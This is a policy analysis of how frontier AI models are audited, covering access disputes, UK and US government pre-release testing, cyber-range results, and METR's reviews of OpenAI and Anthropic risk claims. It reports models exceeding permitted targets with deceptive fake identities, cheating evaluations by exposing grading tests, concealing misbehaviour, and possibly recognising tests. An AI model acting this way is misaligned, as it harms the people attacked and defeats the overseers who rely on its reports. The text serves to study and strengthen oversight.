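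According to Charnock and colleagues, enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and such privacy tools need to handle large computations more efficiently. They also seem better suited to a fixed set of tests than to red-teaming, where the auditor reads each answer before deciding what to try next. For now, an auditor who needs to explore a frontier model will probably have to work on the company's premises or through its interface.

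### Developers' objections

Trade secrets are the most obvious concern. Someone who analyses enough of a model's output probabilities, for example, can learn details of its size and architecture. But ordinary API access carries some of the same risk. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which outsiders used it to work out characteristics of a model, extract training data and copy a model's abilities. Companies already accept this risk from paying customers, whom they know less well than an auditor under contract. The concern is stronger for weights and training methods, which companies do not sell to anyone, and having auditors work on site is a reasonable way to address it.

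A leak could also harm the public. Criminals could use a helpful-only model or an auditor's notes on how to remove a model's safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely, and that technical, legal and physical controls can probably reduce the risk enough. Much of their evidence comes from other industries. Every additional person with access still adds some risk, so it makes sense to give the most dangerous material only to the few auditors who need it.

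Export controls are harder to deal with. Brundage and colleagues note that they may restrict foreign nationals' access to certain information. Using a secure room doesn't lift that restriction, so the auditing firm may have to assign other staff, which could be difficult in such a small field. Privacy law can also prevent a company from handing over its users' conversations, though removing names or analysing the conversations on the company's own servers may avoid this problem.

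Companies also worry that auditors will pass ideas between rivals. An auditor who has seen how one developer solved a training problem can't forget it when auditing the next. Confidentiality agreements forbid auditors from passing on documents, but they protect know-how poorly, because an auditor may use it without noticing. Separate teams for competing clients would be more effective, but they require more experts. This objection seems to justify limits on who audits whom, but it does not justify excluding all auditors.

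Finally, access takes time from staff who are usually busy preparing a release. A single contact person and standard contract terms, such as those in AEF-1, would reduce the burden. Charnock and colleagues also argue that the benefits of wider access might outweigh its drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for outside assessments. This argument is weak, because a company that volunteers for a week of sampling has shown only that it considers that much access worthwhile.

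When a company refuses one kind of access, an auditor can sometimes ask for another. Goyal and colleagues describe an "exchange rate" between access, data and computing power. In their experiments, a company could withhold a classifier's internals in a bias audit and compensate by allowing more queries. In the test for faked answers, no number of queries made up for seeing only yes-or-no outputs.

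### Time, computing power and rate limits

Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. In one to three weeks, testers can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they rarely have time to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong. The 160 person-hours in the sandbagging game equal one working week for four people. Those auditors misclassified four models out of five, even though they had prepared their methods in advance.

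Besides causing delay, longer access could leave auditors with a thorough report on a version that nobody will use, because the company may keep changing the model during the 20 days. The auditors would then need time at the end to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

Limits on the number of requests restrict how low a failure rate an auditor can demonstrate. If a company allows ten requests a minute, the auditor can send about 100,000 in a week. If none of them produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 34,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take nearly seven months. The bound is higher for longer tasks because the auditor can run fewer of them. If each hacking exercise takes two hours and the auditor can run five at once, they can complete 420 in a week, which gives a bound of about 0.7% if none produces a failure.

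Auditors also need computing power to run, repeat and score their tests. Brundage and colleagues say that outside assessors generally have a fraction of a developer's computing budget, staff and specialised tools. They want auditors to receive enough resources for the work, along with technical help from the company. Otherwise, a company could formally grant excellent access to an auditor who lacked the resources to use it.

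### When a company refuses

If the imaginary company says its filter was on throughout the past year but won't let the auditor see the logs, the auditor can't confirm the claim, however well the filter performed in tests, and should say so. Brundage and colleagues want the audit report to list anything excluded from its scope and give the reason, including denial of access. Reporting these limits matters even when nobody has acted in bad faith. According to Goyal and colleagues, outsiders who investigated a 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face could not query the main model involved. Readers need to know that to judge the findings.

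If a company refuses a request without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should make an *adverse inference*, which means treating the refusal as evidence against the company. They cite two financial auditing standards, ISA 705 and AS 3105, as precedents.

How much a refusal proves depends on how often honest companies refuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the filter was off, that a company with something to hide would refuse 60% of the time, and that an honest one would refuse 20% of the time to protect its users' privacy. After a refusal, the chance that the filter was off is

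(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 25%.

That is two and a half times the original figure, but the company is still more likely to be honest than not. If honest companies refused as often as dishonest ones, a refusal would not be evidence of dishonesty. Refusal is more informative when the company has been offered a secure alternative, because caution may explain why it won't email its logs, but is a much weaker reason for also refusing to let a screened auditor read a sample in its own office.

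Auditors should also limit what they infer from a refusal to the claims that the missing evidence bears on. If a company refuses to show the logs, they have reason to doubt its claim about the filter, and perhaps related claims about monitoring, but not its account of its laboratory tests. Auditors may also ask for too much, so Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle disputes quickly. Speed is essential if the auditor has only a week, because a company could avoid most of the scrutiny by arguing about access for five days, even if it lost the argument.

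## Testing before release by the UK and US government institutes

Two government bodies already get some of this access to frontier models before release, which developers give voluntarily. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department. Both began as AI Safety Institutes. The American body changed its name again in autumn 2026, at about the time an executive order directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.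 It signed or renegotiated its agreements with developers under the name CAISI.

The two bodies differ greatly in funding and stability. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, a Spanish version of an Associated Press story. CAISI hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since.

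### What the developers agreed to

By February 2024, the UK's AISI was testing models before their release. In April it agreed with the US institute to run joint tests and share access to models. The US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The two institutes then published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December, both included in AISI's dated list of posts. By the end of 2025, AISI had tested more than 30 models.

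CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that remain unreleased. CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements to reflect new instructions from the Commerce Secretary. AISI announced its own partnership with Microsoft the same day.

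The American agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some of the testing can take place in classified facilities. The announcement sets no minimum for what a developer must provide or for how long, and it does not commit CAISI to publishing anything.

### From handover to publication

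The two institutes test models with their safeguards on and off. But most of AISI's best-known results from 2026 come from models with their filters off, so those results don't describe the product customers use.

CAISI concentrates on national security, especially cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) notes. AISI covers these too and has also published work on persuasion, flattery, and whether models would sabotage safety research. Of the four categories of risk that Brundage et al. list, this work covers misuse well and unintended behaviour partially. It does not cover how well a company protects its own model weights.

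Both institutes build their own tests, which makes it harder for developers to train for them. CAISI's latest, DualChem, is a set of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* quotes a Scale executive saying they held the data back so that no model could have seen it. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. When a model recognised that a question might have a dangerous use, it usually answered anyway.

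How long the testers get is harder to establish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the number of runs and the computing budget but not the number of days. AISI's hardest hacking exercise gives some idea of the time needed. A typical run takes about 15 hours, so twelve runs in sequence would take seven and a half days, slightly more than the week that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had for all their work. Running them in parallel would shorten this, if the developer's rate limits allow it.

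The results go first to the developer and the government. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that the British Prime Minister saw the institute's December 2026 results before the institute published them. The public usually gets a blog post and sometimes a paper. For OpenAI's most capable models of 2026, the results were published after release. Those on GPT-6 Astra's conduct in simulated attacks came 25 days after, and those on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came about two weeks after.

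### Flaws found in 2025

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf, is the best-documented example of a government tester finding a problem that the developer then had to fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and pose as the customer on other websites.

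The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections would block an attack. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. A team with only a few days might well have stopped before finding this attack.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent was only partly a success for testing before release, though people often cite it as one. CAISI used its early access to learn how the system fitted together, but red-teamed it after release, when customers were already using it. That was still far better than a criminal finding the flaws first.

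In the 2025 work, AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, in cooperation with the company. It had a similar arrangement with Anthropic. According to AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, these collaborations are meant to help governments understand the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. OpenAI describes quick exchanges with the testers to resolve the problems they found. Both accounts come from parties to the work, and OpenAI chose which examples to share. The accounts are good evidence that the testers find real flaws, but they give little indication of how many remain.

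### Hacking tests in 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it too powerful for general release. AISI had early access, and Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* describes AISI's task as finding out whether the model was a step change in hacking ability. AISI had run the same kinds of test since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models.

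The simpler tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos succeeded 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports a later AISI comparison that put Mythos at 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. Mythos's own score differs by 4.4 points between the two publications, so the 2.8-point gap between the models evidently means little.

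AISI also used *cyber ranges*, simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network. Capturing it requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, and completed an average of 22 steps over ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model. Mythos failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems. A month later, a newer version of Mythos solved both ranges in AISI's tests (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

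AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. To succeed, a model had to obtain a reusable credential for an administrator's account. AISI gave the model the goal but no hints, disconnected the range from the internet, and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on 1 December 2026.

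The table gives the number of successful runs. The last column shows the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, calculated from those numbers assuming the runs were independent.

| Model | Range | Successful runs | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
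| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Ten runs are enough to show that a model can complete a task, but not to rank models that succeed about equally often. If both versions of Mythos were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes would appear more than a third of the time. The main evidence that the newer version had improved is its result on Cooling Tower, which no model had solved before. The Zero Energy result is clearer, because an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt.

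These tests may understate what the models can do. Mythos was still making progress when it reached its limit of 100 million *tokens*, the word fragments that models read and write. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* quotes AISI as saying that the Astra models' abilities "likely exceed" what it reported. However, the ranges are easier than many real targets. The Last Ones had no defenders, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team watching.

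AISI also made a mistake when setting up Zero Energy. The models began with more access to internal systems than the researchers intended, though without login details, Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The exercise therefore measured what an attacker could do after gaining initial access to a network. It did not show a model breaking in from outside, though some headlines implied it did. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warning against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

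Rapid progress is also a problem for the testers. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, a test that took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on its first try, and a typical run cost only $168 in tokens. Once a model passes a test every time, the test can't show whether the next model is better.

### Attacks nobody asked for

In September, AISI researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a security task in a simulation to test whether it would stay within the permitted targets, rather than how skilled it was. They had access to the model before its public release and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

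Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a *supply-chain attack*, which tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Even after the researchers rewrote the instructions to state explicitly which targets were permitted, Astra occasionally attacked others.

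Help Net Security does not give the number of runs. The percentages are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance. AISI says the main limitation of its findings is that Astra may have detected that it was in a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automated reply that said to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its written reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI could evidently read that reasoning, which ordinary customers may not see in full.

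OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 25 days before this finding, says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. AISI, however, found that Astra attacked forbidden targets more than four times as often as Sol.

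Both results could be correct, since a model may behave better on ordinary coding than on hacking exercises, particularly with its classifiers off. But anyone who read only the system card would have formed too favourable an impression of Astra's behaviour in security work. An auditor would have compared the two results and asked OpenAI which of its tests resembled AISI's.

### The executive order of June 2026

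President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that set up a second route for testing before release. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model". They can also give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners.

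Thirty days is about 21 working days, close to the 20 that the EU Code of Practice considers appropriate for most evaluations. But under the order, the government can expect at most 30 days, and a company that offers three days would also count as participating.

The order assigns work to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The NSA, an intelligence agency, runs classified benchmarks, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine expects assessments under the order to build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

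The White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the framework in September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Protecting the test questions justifies some secrecy, but it doesn't explain withholding the starting date or the rules on who sees the results. Without that information, an insurer or a customer can't tell what it means for a model to have gone through the process.

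Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* collected early reactions. Dave Kasten thought the 30 days a reasonable compromise but asked what the government would learn about models that companies use only in-house. He noted that Anthropic had released Mythos to its own staff about a month before the US government knew of it. Any test tied to release has this weakness, because companies can use a model internally first. Dean Ball, one of Brundage's co-authors, called the order a mistaken step toward licensing models and objected to classifying the details.

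On 16 October, CAISI and two other agencies published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions during training or testing. The agencies advise developers to have independent external auditors and evaluators assess their controls and monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. CAISI did not claim this role for itself. Late in the year, a White House office asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally, according to América TeVé.

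### Applying the definition

A government institute can be the *outsider* that the definition requires. Brundage and colleagues mainly envisage private auditors, partly so that the public needn't rely entirely on governments' expertise and capacity, but their definition doesn't exclude public bodies. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so neither has the worst problem of private auditors, dependence on the client's fee.

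The paper also calls for auditors to be free from political influence, and CAISI now meets that standard less well than it did. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closeness to the White House could bring CAISI more money and attention. Other parts of the US government may also have conflicts of interest. Transformer cites reports that the NSA uses Mythos for offensive operations and that senior officials have discussed taking equity stakes in AI companies.

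*Access* is the condition the institutes meet most clearly. They get models before the public does, with the developer's safeguards removed, and AISI has read models' reasoning. The developer still decides how much access to give and can set terms for it. Before releasing Astra, for example, OpenAI promised to have government agencies test the model and said it would recommend security controls for testers. That was a sensible precaution, given that AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its own tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

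The institutes do less to verify *claims*. AISI's test of Mythos checked Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. The Zero Energy results partly support OpenAI's statement that both Astra models have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. OpenAI's criterion refers to many well-protected systems, but AISI's test used one simulated network and started from inside it.

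These are claims that a model is dangerous. Checking them is worthwhile because a company may exaggerate danger to impress customers, but the public has more to lose from a false claim that a product is safe. A test with safeguards off can't show whether the released product is safe. After the Zero Energy results, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and that the released product has stricter protections, which AISI's results can't confirm or refute. AISI's attacks on safeguards come closer to checking claims of safety, and the 2025 work shows that they can lead to changes in a product.

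AISI mostly compares models with other models rather than with *standards*. It ends its post on Mythos with advice to organisations on defending their networks, and does not judge whether Anthropic handled the model properly. Both institutes have begun to set out good practice, CAISI in its ten practices and AISI in a post of 12 October 2026 on technical best practice for developers. Neither seems to have published a finding on whether a named company met such a standard.

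The tests also cover little of what a company does apart from building models. One exception is a project that AISI described in July 2026, in which its researchers attacked the monitors that frontier companies use internally to watch their AI systems. The project examined a safeguard already in use, and probably comes closer to an audit of company practices than anything else the institutes have published. It did not examine who approves a release or whether staff can raise concerns safely.

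### Publishing and delaying

AISI published its account of Astra's attacks while OpenAI was selling the model, which shows that it can publish findings that embarrass a company it depends on for access. The published record doesn't show whether AISI could have released the same account on 2 September, the day before the model's release. The delay may only reflect the time needed to write up the results, but either way, customers choosing a model in the first week of September did not have the account.

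CAISI's publication record is worse. According to América TeVé, Congress began asking in August 2026 why CAISI had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems. The June order also allows access on terms that include nondisclosure requirements. More than 40 evaluations may have informed the government very well, but the public can't rely on unpublished conclusions.

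Neither institute can stop a release through these voluntary arrangements. AISI has written that companies are "ultimately responsible" for the safety of their models. The US executive order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing Voluntary Federal Access to Frontier AI Models*. Informal pressure may still have considerable influence, since few companies would want to explain after a disaster why they had ignored a government warning.

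The institutes can still be auditors despite this lack of power, since financial auditors can't close a company either. But a financial auditor's clients know that an unfavourable opinion will be published on a fixed date, and government testers can't count on their findings being published that way.

### Whether to call it an audit

The best-documented tests are closest to AAL-1, the lowest of the four assurance levels. AISI's hacking tests take more effort and skill than that level requires. Few private firms could spend five months building a network for a model to attack, as AISI did with help from the national cybersecurity agency. AISI's work on companies' internal monitors resembles part of AAL-2.

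AISI's published accounts of Mythos and the Astra models don't mention reviewing company documents or interviewing staff, which even an AAL-1 audit would include to some extent. They also don't describe checking that the tested version matches the released one, which an AAL-2 auditor would do. Excellent testing would not make up for the absence of these steps, because the levels describe how well an auditor can vouch for a conclusion about the company, whereas AISI draws conclusions about models.

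The case for calling these tests audits is that the institutes are outsiders with expertise, can see what the public can't, and sometimes publish results that a developer would prefer to keep quiet. No private evaluator has all of these advantages and public funding. A stricter definition could also make people undervalue the best outside evidence about several of the most dangerous models.

The stricter meaning of "audit" still seems right. A hospital that hears that AISI "audited" GPT-6 Astra would assume that somebody had checked the system card and the safeguards on the product it is buying, but AISI's published tests of Astra covered neither. "Review" doesn't fit well either, because a reviewer such as METR examines a company's argument that its model is safe, while the institutes' published work mostly provides measurements that the company would have to account for in such an argument.

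Those measurements would be very useful to someone auditing OpenAI, who could take AISI's finding about attacks on forbidden targets, request the transcripts behind the claim that Astra stays within its scope, and run both sets of tests on the version that customers use. OpenAI would have to open its records and AISI would have to share its test environment, but the current agreements don't appear to oblige either of them to do so.

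## Outside tests and reviews reported in system cards and risk reports

Private evaluators also examine frontier models, and developers often summarise their findings in system cards. An evaluator may *test* a model, which means running it and reporting what it did, or *review* a company's risk assessment, which means reading the company's evidence and judging whether its conclusion follows.

A reader of a system card needs to know whether the outside party ran tests or reviewed the company's argument. A company can still misinterpret the results of a good test, and a reviewer can approve a sensible argument that is based on wrong data.

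### What testers saw of GPT-5

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is one of the fuller accounts of outside testing by a developer. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of hacking, laboratory planning, long unsupervised tasks, and whether the model would deceive people or evade oversight. Testers got early versions of the model and some of OpenAI's own results. Those working on hacking and biology could use the model with and without its safety measures, and several other organisations could read its chain of thought. Where necessary, OpenAI agreed not to retain the test data.

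This is much more than the black-box access most outside evaluators had at the time. But OpenAI describes the access for the group as a whole, so readers can't always tell what access each organisation got.

OpenAI also asked biology experts to try their own scenarios on helpful-only models, for both GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. The experts rated how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves compared with a novice, and OpenAI used the ratings to check its claims about how far the models could help a motivated beginner. The experts could spot bad advice that an automated test would miss, but an expert may also fill a gap in the instructions without noticing it. A trial with real novices would be better evidence than experts' opinions about what a novice could do.

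### When the model cheated

METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model, on 26 June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final version and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual guardrails. METR could read the raw chain of thought. OpenAI also provided updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up Codex, its software that lets a model carry out programming tasks. METR does not say how long it had for the evaluation.

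METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. But METR caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

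METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, by discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A hypothetical example shows why the way cheating is counted matters so much. Suppose the model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the evaluator discards the five cheating attempts. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%, so it would be under 20 hours by the first method and over 20 hours by the other two.

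None of the methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

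METR published all three estimates and said none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, based on the long-term trend in AI progress and other benchmark scores OpenAI had supplied. METR therefore did not believe that the model could fully automate AI research or met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

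OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, makes the stronger claim that the model does not reach even the "High" threshold, which is lower than Critical. METR's published conclusion is compatible with this claim but does not confirm it. A customer who knew only that METR had evaluated the model could easily assume that METR had confirmed the claim.

METR also drew a conclusion about OpenAI's monitoring from the cheating. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the bad behaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. That inference is reasonable for a model that misbehaves openly but much weaker for one that hides its misbehaviour well.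 METR said it might worry more if future models appeared to behave better, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It added that ordinary pre-release testing can't settle this question, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

### METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 risk report

In its 2025 report on sabotage risk, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. It claimed that the model was unreliable on long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while carrying them out, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Anthropic then examined nine ways sabotage might lead to catastrophe, such as the model poisoning its successors' training data or running copies of itself without permission.

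Anthropic (2025) described METR's review as a pilot of a possible future accountability process. No decision under Anthropic's safety framework depended on the report, because the company had already determined that Opus 4 was below the relevant threshold. An unfavourable review would have embarrassed the company but would not have triggered any restriction under the framework.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. The process began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft with a small team at METR, and ended with publication on 28 October. METR saw the full report, the draft review by Anthropic's own staff, samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour, and the internal evidence for the decision about the threshold. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an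 early version of Opus 4.

METR asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions in an *assurance checklist*. For example, it asked whether Anthropic had trained the model in a way that would lower its scores on dangerous abilities without any visible sign, and whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform during training. METR also asked Anthropic to let its own employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

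It then asked for more detail on five subjects:

- *Monitors.* METR asked how Anthropic had checked that its monitoring worked, and Anthropic supplied evidence. METR considered running a test of its own but decided, after consulting Anthropic's researchers, that its data did not match what the monitors were looking for.
- *A deceptive persona.* Early versions of the model had sometimes behaved like a "deceptive AI" character. Anthropic provided evidence about this and about what it had done in response.
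- *Growth between models.* Anthropic explained how it had estimated the increase in effective computing power between models. METR could not directly verify the estimates.
- *Pressure on the chain of thought.* METR asked how far training had pushed the model towards writing harmless-looking reasoning.
- *Whistleblowing.* Anthropic said it had received no reports of its safety policy being broken in relation to sabotage risk.

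The question about the chain of thought produced the most important result. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may stop writing them down but still have them. Anthropic had answered in the checklist that such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

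This is good evidence that an outsider's questions can lead a company to correct a mistaken belief about its own model. However, Anthropic's staff found the error, and METR did not inspect the training records itself. If Anthropic had given a wrong answer that METR didn't think to pursue, the answer would probably have gone uncorrected.

METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of publication, METR had interviewed only one person. That person's account did not differ substantially from Anthropic's answers, but one interview is too little to verify them.

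METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It accepted the claim about unreliability on complex tasks and mostly accepted the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might act on bad goals "instinctively", without reasoning about them in writing. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited, but said Anthropic's evidence did not rule it out. The model might also have learned to recognise tests without ever mentioning this in writing, which would make its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.

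Anthropic cited its auditors' success in auditing games, where auditors look for flaws planted in a model. METR replied that these flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so finding them is weak evidence that auditors would find a subtle one.

METR also compared the full report with the public version to check whether each redaction fitted the reason Anthropic gave for it and whether the missing text affected METR's conclusions. It found the redactions small, accurately marked and justified on balance. Some of the redacted material did matter, because it concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than earlier models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public description of what it had shared on this point. Readers who suspect that companies use confidentiality to hide bad news now have METR's judgment of the redactions as well as Anthropic's, though they have to trust METR.

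An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 significant issues and 9 minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had addressed METR's points. Fixing problems before publication improves the report, but the public doesn't see what the report's first draft got wrong.

### The 2026 reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

METR dealt with that problem in 2026 by publishing two versions of each review. One covered the report as Anthropic first submitted it, and the other took account of planned corrections. When it announced the first of these reviews, METR (2026) recommended that readers use the version about the original report.

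METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the five passages that Anthropic had redacted and got answers to more than two dozen questions. It again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but it was less satisfied with the argument than the year before.

One major objection was that Anthropic had not analysed in depth whether the model knew when it was being tested. METR had also seen Opus 4.6 misbehave in minor ways that Anthropic's tests had missed, and suspected that there were more. The other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence of what the model could *not* do, and relied mainly on a small survey of its employees.

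The private correspondence affected METR's view in ways that the public report could not. For example, Anthropic told METR that a test of whether the model could secretly complete harmful side tasks had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's skill. This made METR less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

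The central issue in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 was not close to replacing an entry-level researcher, and therefore that the risk of the model automating dangerous research was very low. The lowest probability staff could choose for the model becoming a replacement within three months was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. All 16 would have chosen that answer even if each thought the chance was 40%, which is not very low.

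Five of the 16 survey participants had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned that one of the five had never directly said so, which made Anthropic's statement inaccurate. It expected Anthropic to correct the report. METR also objected that Anthropic had contacted only the people with worrying answers, and that the survey's title and wording might have encouraged reassuring ones. It had no specific reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

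METR also found a gap in the reasoning. Even if AI can't fully replace researchers, it might run all the experiments while people choose the direction, which could speed up progress enough to be dangerous.

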